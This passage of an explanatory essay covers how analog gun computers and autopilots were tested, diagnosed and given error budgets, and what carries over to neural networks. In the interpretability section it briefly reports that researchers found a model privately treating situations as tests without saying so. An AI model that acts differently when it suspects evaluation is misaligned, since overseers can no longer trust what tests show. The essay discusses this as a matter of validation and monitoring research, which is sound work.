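# How analog fire control computers and autopilots were validated, and what carries over to learned systems

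## What an analog controller was and what could be inspected

Between the First World War and the 1960s, navies, air forces and airlines came to depend on analog fire control computers and autopilots. The computers worked out where to aim a gun so that its shell would meet a moving target. The autopilots measured an aircraft's motion and moved its control surfaces (elevator, ailerons and rudder) to hold or change its path. Engineers built both from gears, cams and gyroscopes, and later from electrical circuits. Each quantity in a calculation was represented by a physical one, such as the angle of a shaft or the size of a voltage, and the machine combined these directly instead of following a program that someone could read.

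Before lives depended on an analog gun computer, somebody had to decide whether to trust it. Learned systems raise the same problem. Their behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to data, not from rules that a designer wrote, so they have no readable program. The gun computers had no code either, but many people could read the machines themselves. That weakens them as a precedent for accepting unreadable controllers on the strength of tests.

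### The fire control problem

Take an aircraft that flies at 300 knots straight across a gunner's line of sight. It covers about 169 yards every second. If the shell needs ten seconds to get there, the gun has to point at a spot about 1,690 yards ahead of the aircraft, nearly a mile. That distance is the lead:

lead = target speed × time of flight

A 5% error in the speed moves the aiming point by 84 yards. In the formula, the shell's time of flight and the point where it will meet the aircraft depend on each other, so the machine has to find both together. It also has to account for gravity, wind and the shell's spin, which all bend the shell's path, and at sea for the roll and pitch of the deck.

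### How the Computer Mark 1 solved it

The US Navy fitted destroyers, cruisers, battleships and aircraft carriers with the Computer Mark 1 for their 5-inch guns. Each one cost about $75,000. The Navy's *Computer Mark I and Mods* (1945), the handbook for the machine's operators, explains early on that nearly all the gears and shafts in what looked like "a chaotic maze of gearing and motors" only carried motion from one mechanism to the next. A much smaller set of standard mechanisms did the computing.

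| Mechanism | Number in the Mark 1 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Component solver | 9 | Splits a speed into the part along the line of sight and the part across it |
| Disk integrator | 6 | Adds up a changing rate over time |
| Multiplier | 15, of two types | Turns a shaft in proportion to the product of two inputs |
| Cam | 8, besides those inside other mechanisms | Moves a follower according to a curve cut into metal |
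| Differential | more than 150 | Adds or subtracts the rotations of two shafts |

The range calculation shows how these mechanisms fit together. Suppose the ship lies still and a target 20,000 yards away steams at 30 knots for two minutes, covering about 2,000 yards. If its course is 20 degrees off the line to the ship, the range falls by about 1,900 yards and the bearing changes by 2 degrees. At 80 degrees, the range falls by only 250 yards and the bearing changes by 6 degrees. A component solver splits the motion into parts along and across the line of sight. It takes the speed and the angle as inputs and produces speed × cosine and speed × sine. The Mark 1 had one solver for the ship's own motion and one for the target's. A differential added the two parts that lay along the line of sight, and for a surface target the sum was the range rate, the speed at which the distance was changing.

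An integrator then turned the range rate into a distance. A motor spun a flat disk at constant speed while a small ball rested on it. The range rate set the ball's distance from the centre of the disk. The ball did not turn at the centre, and elsewhere it turned faster in proportion to its distance from the centre. The total rotation it passed on was therefore the rate added up over time, or its integral. An informal account on the naval weapons site NavWeaps gives the disk's diameter as about six inches, which left the ball three inches of travel.

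The machine's prediction section multiplied the rates by the time of flight to find where the target would be, then corrected for the shell's curved path.

No instrument measured the target's speed or course directly, so an officer estimated them and phoned the numbers down to the plotting room. The machine sent its computed changes of range, elevation and bearing up to the director, the station high on the ship that held the telescopes and range finder, and these signals turned the sights. If the estimates were correct, the sights stayed on the target without adjustment. If the sights drifted off, the crew cranked them back, and the machine used the size of the correction to improve its estimate of the target's motion. The crew could therefore check the tracking continuously before they fired. Steady sights were good evidence that the tracking was correct, but they did not test the part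 of the machine that computed the shell's path.

### An autopilot as a feedback loop

Correcting the sights in this way is feedback, in which a system measures its own output and uses the measurement to correct it. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering, starts with the governor of a steam engine. Two spinning balls swing outward as the engine speeds up, partly closing the steam valve, and drop as it slows, letting in more steam. The title comes from the engineer George Philbrick, who wrote in 1945 of tasks in which "the alignment error serves as datum for its own annihilation".

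A gyroscopic autopilot does the same with an angle. The spinning wheel keeps its axis pointing in a nearly fixed direction while the aircraft moves around it, so the angle between the axis and the airframe shows how far the nose has strayed. A motor moves the elevator to push the nose back, and the elevator returns to neutral as the error shrinks.

The designer's main choice is the gain, which is how strongly the controller responds to a given error:

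elevator angle = gain × pitch error

With a gain of 0.5, a nose 4 degrees too high produces 2 degrees of elevator. If cargo slides aft, the aircraft may need a steady 1 degree of elevator to fly level. This simple autopilot holds the elevator deflected only while there is an error, so it settles with the nose 2 degrees off, because 0.5 × 2 = 1. A gain of 2 would cut the offset to half a degree.

Too much gain can make an autopilot unstable, because the motor and the aircraft both take time to respond. At high gain the elevator is still pushing hard when the nose passes level, so the nose overshoots, the correction reverses, and the swings can grow. Engineers therefore needed to know the stability margin, meaning how much further the gain or the delay could rise before the loop oscillated out of control. A mechanic could read the gain off a linkage, but stability depends on the whole loop,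 including the aircraft, so inspecting the parts established less about an autopilot than about a gun computer.

### Who could look inside

The designers of the Mark 1 had the equations before anyone cut metal. One small correction shows how close the match was. The director measured the target's bearing on a tilted deck, and the computer needed the bearing in the horizontal plane. The exact formula for the difference would have taken a long chain of mechanisms, so the designers used a shorter one:

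correction = K [ Z(L − L cos 2B) + K₁L · L sin 2B ]

Here B is the bearing measured on the deck, L is the deck's tilt along the line of sight, Z is its tilt at right angles to that, and K and K₁ are constants. A component solver produced L sin 2B and L cos 2B. Two multipliers formed the two products, a differential added them, and a gear ratio supplied K. An engineer could point to the part that produced each term of the equation and see where the designers had traded accuracy for fewer parts.

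The limits of the machine's operating envelope, the range of conditions it was designed for, were just as easy to find. For example, a mechanical stop at a known place kept the machine's value for the target's vertical speed from going past 250 knots downward. When an aircraft dived on the ship faster than that, the crew followed a special drill, setting the target's horizontal speed and rate of climb to zero and cranking an estimate of the diving speed directly into the range-rate shaft.

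Maintainers had a different and very detailed view of the machine. The U.S. Navy's maintenance manual, *Computer Mark I and Modifications* (OP-1064A, 1947), has 871 pages of test procedures, analysis of test errors and overhaul instructions. The error analysis matters most here because a trained man could use it to trace a wrong answer on a test problem back to the mechanism that had caused it. That mechanism could be hard to reach. NavWeaps describes an interior so tightly packed that only a finger would fit between the parts, and special tools three feet long, some with a small lamp on the end and some with bevel gears for turning a screw deep inside.

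Some users saw nothing of the internal mechanism. The Gun Sight Mark 18 was a gyroscopic sight for bomber turrets. The gunner set the enemy's wingspan on a scale, then tracked the aircraft smoothly while using foot pedals to keep a ring of six diamonds closed around it. The sight calculated the lead. The wartime manual *Gun Sight Mark 18* said that gunners did not need to know how the sight was built inside or the theory behind it, and that they "should never dismantle or open up the sighting head".

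Gunners could check the sight from the outside. They put its fixed cross on a distant object and switched to the moving dot, which had to fall within one mil (about a yard at a thousand yards) of the same object. Then they swung the turret slowly to the right. The dot had to lag behind the cross, and lag less when they set a short range. In a few minutes, someone who didn't know how the sight worked could find out whether it responded in the right direction and by roughly the right amount. If the gyro failed, the fixed cross and its ring still served as an ordinary sight.

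Operators of the Mark 1 were also users, but the U.S. Navy urged them to study the inside of the machine, on the grounds that this would help them run it. An operator who worked from memorised instructions was likely to miss signs of trouble. Whether a controller was a closed box therefore depended on a person's role. The turret gunner could use the sight without understanding it because a mechanic had opened it, and the mechanic could adjust it because a designer had documented each part's purpose.

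### Right answers and hits

All this access helped much more with what engineers now call verification than with validation. Verification means checking whether the machine does what the equations and drawings that specify it require, and validation means checking whether it does its job. For a gun computer, that job is to make the shells arrive where the target is.

A machine can calculate correctly and still give the wrong answer if its assumptions don't hold. The Mark 1's solution held only while the target kept its course and speed, as the U.S. Navy warned operators in capital letters. If the pilot of an aircraft flying at 300 knots begins a turn when the gun fires, with a sideways acceleration equal to gravity, the aircraft will be more than 500 yards from the predicted point ten seconds later, even if every gear in the computer works perfectly. Gun wear could cause a similar error.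 The ballistic data assumed a new gun, NavWeaps explains, so the crew had to work out the shell's current muzzle velocity and enter it by hand. If that figure was out of date, the computer accurately calculated a solution for the wrong velocity.

The deck correction above deliberately departs from the exact equation, but the designers judged it close enough for gunnery. The Mark 18 manual claims that the sight "handles all situations equally well", which is a claim about fitness that no check with a fixed cross and a turning turret could support. It also warns that the sight will not compute properly if the gunner tracks jerkily.

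### What the weights of a learned system reveal

Most learned systems today are neural networks. A network is a very long chain of small sums. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and in a common design passes on the total if it is above zero and otherwise passes on nothing:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, over a huge number of examples, to reduce the error. When training ends, the developer can freeze the weights, which then stay as fixed as the gears in an analog computer.

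A trained neural network is in one respect easier to inspect than the Mark 1. Anyone who has the file can read every weight exactly, run the same input twice, and record every number in between, with no bent shafts or worn gear teeth to affect the results. But nobody chose what each weight would do. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that such systems "are grown more than they are built", and describes what one sees inside as "vast matrices of billions of numbers". The Mark 1's designers began with an equation and built a mechanism to compute it, whereas researchers studying a trained network have to work out the equation from the mechanism, if a compact one exists.

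That search is the field of interpretability. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its method for tracing a language model's internal steps captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Late that year Google DeepMind's team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains. Anthropic's team, whose long-term aim had been to understand a network's mechanisms fully, has now done much the same. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a turn toward work that can help safety within about 18 months. The company needs interpretability now to find out why its models have sometimes misbehaved and to catch such behaviour as it happens. This is somewhat urgent because newer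 models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes their written reasoning a poorer guide to what goes on inside.

One newer approach is to translate internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a language model's internal state in text and another to rebuild that state from the text alone. If the rebuilt numbers come close to the originals, the description must have carried information about the state. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method and found cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. They had to confirm such findings by independent means, because nothing in the training rewards a description for being faithful. A dial on the Mark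 1 showed the target's height because a shaft connected it to the mechanism that computed height, whereas the text description comes from another learned system that itself needs validating. Anthropic uses tools of this kind in its monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful. It argues that researchers have misread the evidence that networks tangle unrelated concepts together. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the counted units had one main function, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. The image recognition results are more relevant to systems with a single task. After ordinary changes to the architecture of an older image classifier, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.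 Cammarata calls the overall view a working hypothesis and admits that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a pseudonymous reply by testingthewaters (2026), finds the work well thought through but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether it applies to those laboratories' unpublished designs.

Even if Cammarata is right, a neuron's name tells a tester less than was known about a component solver. The solver came with known limits and a formula that gave its output for any input. The label "responds to cars" provides neither, so a tester can't tell from it how large an error to expect or where the response will stop. The name could also be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular methods produce plausible explanations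 even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit rival hypotheses. The Navy's mechanics never had to do that for a component solver, because it was built from a drawing.

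## Running problems with known answers

Because the Mark 1 was designed from a set of equations, anyone with those equations could calculate the correct outputs. The U.S. Navy therefore checked the machine against answers calculated in advance. A crew set up a problem with the handcranks, read the dials, and compared the readings with those answers. *Computer Mark 1 and Mods Maintenance*, a manual from the Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy's weapons office, describes the routine. A separate log book held the problems, the answers, the permitted errors and the timetable for the tests. Crews also ran a complete set of tests after any repair or readjustment.

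### Fifteen problems with the clock stopped

The A tests were static. The crew switched off the time motor, which drove every calculation involving elapsed time, so the inputs stayed constant and the outputs settled.

In the first of the fifteen problems, an aircraft 10,000 yards away flies straight at the ship at 300 knots while climbing at 100 knots. The ship steams toward it at 38 knots, and the deck tilts 15 degrees in one direction and 5 in the other. With the wind, the shell's muzzle velocity and the rest, the crew had 17 values to set. They then wrote down 12 results, among them the bearing and elevation for the guns and the time for the shell's fuze. The correct gun bearing was 348°19′. If the dial showed 348°22′, the error was +3 minutes of arc, or a twentieth of a degree:

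error = reading − calculated value

At the predicted range of 7,724 yards, that is a miss of about 7 yards. Crews had to record whether each error was plus or minus, because tracing its cause later depended on the sign.

The log book listed two correct fuze times for this problem, 13.09 seconds for machines up to serial number 780 and 13.77 seconds for later ones, because the designers had changed the fuze formula. A real shell fired at a real aircraft has one best fuze time, but an old machine and a new one could both pass while disagreeing by more than half a second. The A tests could verify that a machine computed its formula correctly, but they could not validate the result against real firing.

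The Army relied on the same kind of check, with 18 static problems for one of its radar fire control computers.

### Two limits on error

For each output, the crew averaged the 15 errors, ignoring their signs. This average had to stay below one limit, and the largest single error had to stay below another.

Bad machines could have passed if the test had used only the average limit or only the maximum. The separate computer for star shells, which light up a target at night, had five A problems of its own, and its gun bearing could be off by 8 minutes of arc on average and 18 at most. If four answers were perfect and the fifth was wrong by 30 minutes, the average error would be only 6 minutes, and the machine would fail only on the maximum. If all five answers were wrong by 15 minutes, each would be within the maximum, but the average would be too high.

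The mechanic could also use the two limits to start diagnosing a fault. Errors above the permitted average but below the maximum usually came from wear, especially if they had grown slowly. An error above the maximum more often meant that something had broken, come apart or slipped out of adjustment.

### Letting time run

The B tests mainly checked the disk integrators, which the A tests could not check because they were run with the clock stopped. The B tests had eleven problems each for range, elevation and bearing. The crew held the speeds and angles constant, ran the time shaft for a set interval, and read how far the dial had moved.

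In range problem 2 the ship steams at 35 knots toward a target that approaches at 395 knots, so they close at 430 knots, or 14,525 yards per minute. The range starts at 22,000 yards. After 30 seconds it should have fallen by 7,263 yards, to 14,737. In the bureau's worked example the dial reads 14,740, an error of 3 yards. The crew then divided by the elapsed time:

rate error = error ÷ minutes elapsed = 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 yards per minute

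| Time (min:sec) | Calculated range (yards) | Reading (yards) | Error (yards) | Rate error (yards per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:30 | 14,737 | 14,740 | +3 | 6 |
| 1:00 | 7,475 | 7,480 | +5 | 5 |
| 1:30 | 212 | 220 | +8 | 5 |

The error keeps growing, but the rate error (the error divided by time) hardly changes, so it describes the fault in a single number. One would expect this from an integrator whose ball sits very slightly out of place, because the integrator gains or loses a little on every turn of the disk.

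The limits applied to the range problems as a group, except for one with zero speed, which had its own limit. The average rate error across the group could not exceed 26 yards per minute, and no single rate error could exceed 78. In the bureau's sample results, problem 3 averaged 28, but the machine passed because the average over ten problems was 21.5 and the worst rate error was 72. The limit of 78 yards per minute is about half a percent of the closing speed in problem 2.

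The operator needed some skill to run the tests. The integrators could slip if the motor started suddenly, so the operator first cranked the time shaft up to speed by hand. An operator who ran past the 30-second mark had to start the problem again, because turning the shaft backward could damage the regulator that kept the time.

### Why the problems were extreme

In bearing problem 33, an aircraft circles a stationary ship at 395 knots, so close that its bearing changes by more than 611 degrees per minute. In three minutes it goes round the ship a little over five times. Gun crews did not expect to meet such a target, but the Bureau of Ordnance chose extreme cases because they made errors in the mechanisms larger and easy to notice.

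The arithmetic of bearing shows how strong the effect is. For a target at sea level,

bearing rate = speed across the line of sight ÷ range

A small range error therefore changes the bearing rate in proportion to 1 ÷ range². Suppose a target crosses at 395 knots and a faulty gear puts the range off by 17 yards. At 17,000 yards, the bearing should change by about 45 degrees per minute, and the gear alters that rate by less than 0.05 degrees per minute, which would be hard to tell from ordinary wear. At 1,700 yards, the rate should be about 450 degrees per minute, and the same gear alters it by about 4.5 degrees per minute, a hundred times as much.

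This sensitivity could also spoil the test. In the elevation and bearing problems, even a slight drift in range would have masked the fault the crew was looking for. On later machines, the crew could prevent this drift by lifting one gear of the range integrator out of mesh and holding its neighbour still with a small bakelite wedge.

### Feeding the machine its own answers

The C tests were used to check the machine as a whole, because it can perform badly even when its parts are good. In these dynamic tests, the speeds along and across the line of sight changed continuously as the imaginary target moved. In C problem 1, a ship and a target start 14,000 yards apart and both travel at 30 knots. Five minutes later, the range should be 8,682 yards, and the bearing should have swung from 284° to 258°51′.

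For ten of the fourteen C problems, factory staff ran special cables from the machine's outputs back to its inputs, so any error in the computed bearing carried over into the next input. In battle the crew would have corrected these errors as they tracked the target, but the testers let them build up.

The *Computer Mark 1* manual describes how a fault in one quantity can cause an excessive error in another. In its example from problem 10, the bearing starts to change a little too slowly. The machine then has the wrong angle for the target's course, so it computes the wrong range rate, and the range falls too fast. The short range makes the bearing change too fast, which begins to shrink the range error. At the end of the problem, the excessive error is in range, although the fault was a slow start in bearing.

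A machine could also pass the A and B tests and fail these. Its small errors might all be in the same direction, so that a little extra play in the gears pushed the total over the limit. One recommended remedy was to set two of the bearing B problems slightly wrong on purpose, so that the errors cancelled when everything ran together. If a mechanic found a certain dial off by less than half the width of a graduation mark, he was to check further before adjusting it, because someone might have set it that way deliberately.

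This is tuning a machine to its tests, and it could easily have gone wrong. The main protection was that after shifting that dial to improve the C results, the mechanic had to rerun every A, B and C test.

Ships' crews did not normally run the C tests. They could substitute the ship's own director for the special cables, but the results then included the director's errors, and the factory limits no longer applied.

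### What the problems could not reach

The B tests measured time on the machine's own dials, so a computer whose clock ran slow would have passed all 33 problems and then fallen behind a real target. In the time motor test, the operator ran the time dial through 20 minutes and checked it against a stopwatch. If the dial was more than a second off, the regulator might need adjusting.

Another test covered rate control, the mechanism that corrected the crew's first estimate of the target's motion. In one version, the operator slowly increased the range by 450 yards, and the machine's target speed reading had to drop by 88 knots, plus or minus 5. New machines had to meet that limit to be accepted. On ships, the Navy advised mechanics not to readjust a machine that had been working well with errors slightly above 5 knots, because the fault affected only how long the machine took to settle on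 a target, not the gun orders.

The transmission tests checked the miles of wiring and hundreds of switches that carried numbers between the director, the computer and the guns. Each gun had to point within 2 minutes of arc of the bearing the computer sent. Checking every transmitter and receiver through every combination of switches would have taken experienced men several days, so the bureau allowed shortcuts. An experienced operator could send one value from the director through the computer to the guns, check it there, and then watch whether the guns moved smoothly from one end of their travel to the other. A circuit needed a full test only if something looked wrong, so the shortcut relied on the operator to spot faults by eye.

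### From a wrong answer to a worn part

When a problem gave a bad result, the crew checked their arithmetic, moved every input off its setting, and set the whole problem up again. Sometimes the error vanished, but that did not count as a pass, because something had probably been sticking and moving the input had freed it. The mechanic still had to find the cause.

If the error persisted, he ran more problems and looked for a pattern. Suppose that the errors in range problem 2 had been too large. They were all positive, and the range was decreasing. Two quite different faults could produce that, as a simple formula shows:

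measured rate = true rate × (1 + s) + c

Here c is a constant error, such as one from an off-centre integrator carriage, and s is a scale error, such as one from a wrongly placed pin in a component solver that supplies the speed. The constant error shifts the range in the same direction whatever the target does. A scale error makes the machine run too fast or too slow, so the resulting range error changes sign when the target turns away. The mechanic therefore compared problems 2 to 6, in which the range fell, with problems 7 to 11, in which it rose. If all ten errors were positive and the incoming speed was correct, he loosened a locking screw on the range integrator, turned a small adjusting screw counterclockwise, tightened the lock and ran the problems again. He repeated this until the positive errors balanced the negative ones.

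Other error patterns were more specific. Large errors only when the target was high in the sky suggested a fault in the solver that handled rate of climb. If only the answer to problem 7 was wrong, the likely cause was one gear in a different solver.

In the A tests the mechanic could also read many intermediate values, some of them on counters under the covers. If one of these values was correct, so was everything that had gone into it, and he could rule out a whole section of the machine with one reading.

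Once he had narrowed the search to a single mechanism, he gave it a problem of its own. The range multiplier, for example, multiplied the target's speed by the shell's time of flight. At 200 knots and 20 seconds the answer is 2,252 yards, subtracted for an approaching target and added for a receding one. The two results together showed which part was out of position:

| Part out of position | Change in one direction (yards) | Change in the other (yards) |
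|---|---|---|
| None | 2,252 | 2,252 |
| Lead screw (time of flight) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Input rack (speed) | 2,000 | 2,504 |
| Both | 2,100 | 2,400 |

An incorrect time of flight makes both answers wrong by the same amount. An incorrect zero setting for speed raises one answer and lowers the other by the same amount, so the two answers differ but still add up to 4,504.

Some of these checks needed no answer sheet. One in the *Computer Mark 1* manual uses a target flying toward the ship at 400 knots, seen 60 degrees above the horizon. The range should fall at 400 × cos 60°, or 200 knots. If the dial shows anything else, a particular gear is in the wrong position.

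The bureau warned against the temptation to turn a screw until a wrong answer came right, because this usually left the real fault in place and made the errors in the other test problems worse. A clamp that had moved also needed an explanation, because "adjustment clamps do not slip without reason."

The instructions were explicit enough for a beginner to set up the problems and read the dials. The Bureau of Ordnance still wanted testers who knew what the internal mechanisms did, because a beginner could not analyse the results or judge whether the machine was working properly. An experienced operator might feel a handcrank turning stiffly or hear an odd noise while all the numbers were still within limits. When the errors grew, he also had to decide whether to continue to gather more evidence or stop before the machine damaged itself.

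### Answer keys for learned systems

The nearest equivalent for a learned system is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with recorded answers. Sometimes the old method applies unchanged. For example, if a developer trains a neural network to replace the cams that gave the Mark 1 its times of flight, the ballistic tables still supply the right answers, and both limits on error still make sense. A tester can also run a million problems overnight instead of fifteen in a watch.

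A mechanic who doubted the figure of 14,737 yards could recalculate it in a minute, but people mostly train networks for jobs that nobody knows how to write as an equation. When a network finds the runway in a camera image, testers compare its answer with where a person marked the runway. If the two differ by a few pixels, the person may be the one who is wrong.

Without an equation, testers also find it hard to identify the extreme problems. The Navy could use the 1 ÷ range² rule to find where a small fault would look large. A tester can search for images on which the runway network does badly, but has no comparable rule for telling whether the search has found the worst ones. When answers are simply right or wrong, as in naming the object in a picture, testers also can't set a limit on the size of each error. The usual score is an average, which can hide a cluster of similar failures.

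SWE-bench Verified is a well-known programming benchmark whose problems are real requests to fix or change open-source software. An AI model solves a problem if its code passes a set of automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems during training. The first defect lowers scores and the second raises them, so it's hard to tell whether a given score is too high or too low.

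Leaked test problems posed little risk with the Mark 1. It could run the same fifteen problems for years without getting better at them, because it had nowhere to store an answer. A mechanic could adjust the machine to fit those problems, but only to a limited extent, because each screw affected many problems at once. Training a large network adjusts a vast number of weights together, and the network can memorise the answers if the test problems leak into its training data.

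Freezing the weights stops a network from learning during the test, but the test problems may already have been in its training data. A developer can also gradually fit a system to a benchmark by trying fifty versions on it and keeping the best. Developers of single-purpose systems are in a better position than the makers of large language models, because they often collect their own training data and can hold some back for testing. They still have to check for near-copies between the training and test sets, such as neighbouring frames of one video.

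Tracing errors carries over least well to learned systems. Suppose a network puts the edge of the runway 40 metres too far to the left. The tester has no list of correct internal values to check against. The usual remedy is to collect more images like the failed one and retrain. Retraining can change every weight in the network, so the earlier passes no longer apply and the tester has to rerun the whole benchmark, though that takes little effort. The bureau's warning about turning a screw to fix one answer applies with more force here, because retraining on the failed images may well correct those answers and make others worse.

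Designers can recover some of the old traceability by dividing the job into steps. One network might mark the corners of the runway, and ordinary geometry could then give the aircraft's position. A tester can check the marked corners, much like a counter under one of the Mark 1's covers. If they are wrong, though, the tester can trace the fault only as far as the network, not to a part inside it.

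Periodic retesting also serves a different purpose for learned systems. The Navy repeated its problems largely because gears wear and clamps slip. Frozen weights don't wear out, and a checksum, a short number computed from the file, is enough to show that nobody has altered them. But the camera can get dirty or shift on its mount, and the airport can repaint its runway. A benchmark of stored images will miss these changes, just as the B tests missed a slow clock, so the tester needs new pictures taken through the actual camera.

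## Adding up tolerances and testing at a few points

Fifteen test problems cover very few of the situations a gun computer could meet. To trust it in the others, engineers had to know how small errors in the parts would add up at the output, which they could calculate. They also had to know how the machine would behave in situations that fell between the test problems, and for that they relied on their knowledge of how it was built.

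### Errors on paper and errors in metal

Some of a gun computer's errors came from its design. When the designers replaced an exact formula with a simpler one, as they did for the Mark 1's deck correction, every machine of that design made the same error for the same inputs. Other errors came from manufacture and wear. These varied from machine to machine, because a pin might sit slightly out of place in one and a gear might loosen over the years in another.

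The A tests took their answers from the machine's own formulas, so designers had to study their approximations separately. *Fire Control Computing Systems* (1970), a U.S. Army Materiel Command handbook for design engineers, points out that they could do this before the machine was built. A design error is the difference between two formulas, and an engineer can calculate it for any inputs.

The handbook works through the case of the XM17, a computer that the Army developed for tanks. When a tank stands on a slope, the axle on which its gun pivots tilts too. This tilt is called cant, and it means that raising the gun also swings it sideways. At 15 degrees of cant, raising the barrel by 50 mils moves it about 50 × sin 15°, or 13 mils, to the side. That is a miss of 26 yards at a range of 2,000 yards. The standard computer in the M60 tank ignored cant. The XM17 corrected for it with two short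 formulas:

sideways correction = A + E sin C

upward correction = E cos C − A sin C

Here E and A are the upward and sideways angles by which the gun would have to move off the line of sight if the tank were level, and C is the cant. The exact trigonometry is longer. To measure the error from this shortcut, engineers at the Army's Frankford Arsenal calculated the gun's movements on paper. They pointed it at a target and applied the correction. Because the cant changes as the turret turns, they recalculated it and repeated the steps until the figures stopped changing. Then they compared the gun's final direction with the correct one.

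On a 5-degree slope, with E at 25 mils and A at 3, the worst sideways error was about 0.07 mil. On a 15-degree slope, with E at 50 mils and A at 5, it was about 0.5 mil, or a yard at 2,000 yards. Restoring one of the factors the designers had dropped would have reduced that error to 0.3 mil. Restoring both would have reduced it to 0.2 mil, but the worst upward error would have risen from 0.07 to 0.12 mil.

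The U.S. Army Materiel Command wanted designers to ask, before adopting the better formula, whether the improvement would matter compared with all the other errors in tank gunnery. The answer depends on how errors combine.

### How errors combine

Take the formula for lead again, with a target that moves at 150 yards per second and a shell that needs 20 seconds to reach it:

lead = target speed × time of flight = 150 × 20 = 3,000 yards

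Suppose the speed is uncertain by 2 yards per second and the time by 0.1 seconds. To find what each uncertainty does to the lead, multiply it by the sensitivity, which is the change in the output for one unit of change in the input. An extra yard per second adds 20 yards to the lead, and an extra second adds 150:

error from speed = 20 × 2 = 40 yards

error from time = 150 × 0.1 = 15 yards

If both errors push the same way, the lead is wrong by 55 yards. This is the worst-case sum. For any number of inputs, with sensitivities s and errors e, it is

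worst error = |s₁| e₁ + |s₂| e₂ + …

Independent errors rarely all reach their largest values at once and in the same direction, so they usually cancel in part. What adds up in that case is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, which is the usual measure of spread:

output variance = s₁² × variance₁ + s₂² × variance₂ + …

Taking the square root gives the root-sum-square. In the example it is √(40² + 15²), or about 43 yards.

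The gap between the worst-case and root-sum-square estimates grows with the number of parts. A hundred independent errors of 1 yard each give a worst case of 100 yards and a root-sum-square of 10 yards. A designer who insisted on the worst case might have to order parts ten times as precise to meet the same error limit.

It's easy to misread the 43 yards, though. If 2 yards per second and 0.1 seconds are hard limits, the lead can't be off by more than about 55 yards. If they are standard deviations and the errors follow a bell curve, 43 yards is also a standard deviation, and the error will exceed 55 yards about one time in five.

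Both calculations assume that the sensitivities stay constant over errors of this size, which is nearly true here. A speed of 152 and a time of 20.1 give a lead of 3,055.2 yards, so the assumption causes an error of only 0.2 yards. It would be less accurate for the bearing rate of a very close target, where a small change in range also changes the sensitivity.

The root-sum-square also requires the errors to be independent. If one cause, such as a warm plotting room, increases both errors together, the 40 and the 15 add to 55 again. Some Mark 1s passed the A and B tests and then failed the C tests because their errors added up in this way.

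### Dividing up the permitted error

An engineer can run the same calculation backwards to set an error budget, which divides the total allowed error among the inputs. Suppose the customer will accept 25 yards of error in the lead, and nobody can improve the figure for time of flight, which contributes 15 yards. That leaves √(25² − 15²), or 20 yards, for the speed, so the crew has to measure the speed to within 1 yard per second. Improving only the time of flight would be wasted effort, since even a perfect figure would leave an error of 40 yards from the old speed measurement.

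The Army's handbooks made this work part of a fixed design sequence. In the U.S. Army Materiel Command's *Fire Control Systems* (1968), the general volume of the series, engineers analyse the gunnery problem, choose a mathematical model and then build a mechanism to compute it. The Department of Defense's *Fire Control Systems* (1996) kept that order and added computerisation to the last step.

The error budget started with errors in the model. The U.S. Army Materiel Command told designers to write the most exact model they could, then work out the range of every quantity in a sum. If a quantity was always smaller than the permitted error, they could drop it. If it was somewhat larger, they might replace it with a constant. Simplifying this way was completely safe only when the small quantity's maximum was well below the large quantity's minimum. Otherwise, the designer had to find out how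 often the two were close in size.

For the machine itself, the engineer wrote one equation for each component:

error in output = sum of (sensitivity × error in each input) + the component's own error

Many of the inputs came from other components, sometimes in a loop, so the engineer solved all the equations together to get the errors at the two or three outputs that went to the gun.

The handbook allows a root-sum-square total for each output but notes that engineers usually kept two figures, one for bias and one for noise. Bias is a systematic error, for example from an amplifier that has drifted. Noise is random, and most of it came from the radar or other device that tracked the target. Combining the two can mislead, because a moderate amount of noise increases the combined error but can also raise the chance of a hit. For example, if bias makes every shell burst 30 yards to the left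 of an aircraft and shells do damage only within 10 yards, they all miss, but some noise would make a few burst close enough. Smoothing the computer's inputs more heavily removes more noise but makes the computer respond later when the target moves.

A budget gives at least a rough answer for the XM17. Suppose that wind, range-finding errors and everything else scatter the shots by 2 mils, a figure invented for this example. The short formula's worst error, 0.5 mils, brings the total to √(2² + 0.5²), or 2.06 mils. With the better formula, the total is 2.01 mils. The additional mechanism would make the tank about 2.5% more accurate on a steep slope and hardly more accurate on a gentle one. To get real figures, the U.S. Army Materiel Command called for a study of the whole system before anyone began an improved design. The study would cover how often tanks stand at each angle of cant, and it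 would set the requirements for the individual components.

Adding the separate errors works only while every component stays within its normal range. A burst of noise can push an amplifier to its limit, where it amplifies less than it should. Every other signal passing through it then comes out wrong too, so the total error is no longer the sum of the separate errors.

### Parnas on hidden surprises

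Staying in range also matters in a well-known argument for why people could trust analog machines more than software. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft, resigned in June 1985 from a panel that advised on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. He sent eight short essays with his resignation letter, and in the first he asked why software was so much less reliable than other engineering products (Parnas, 1985, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*).

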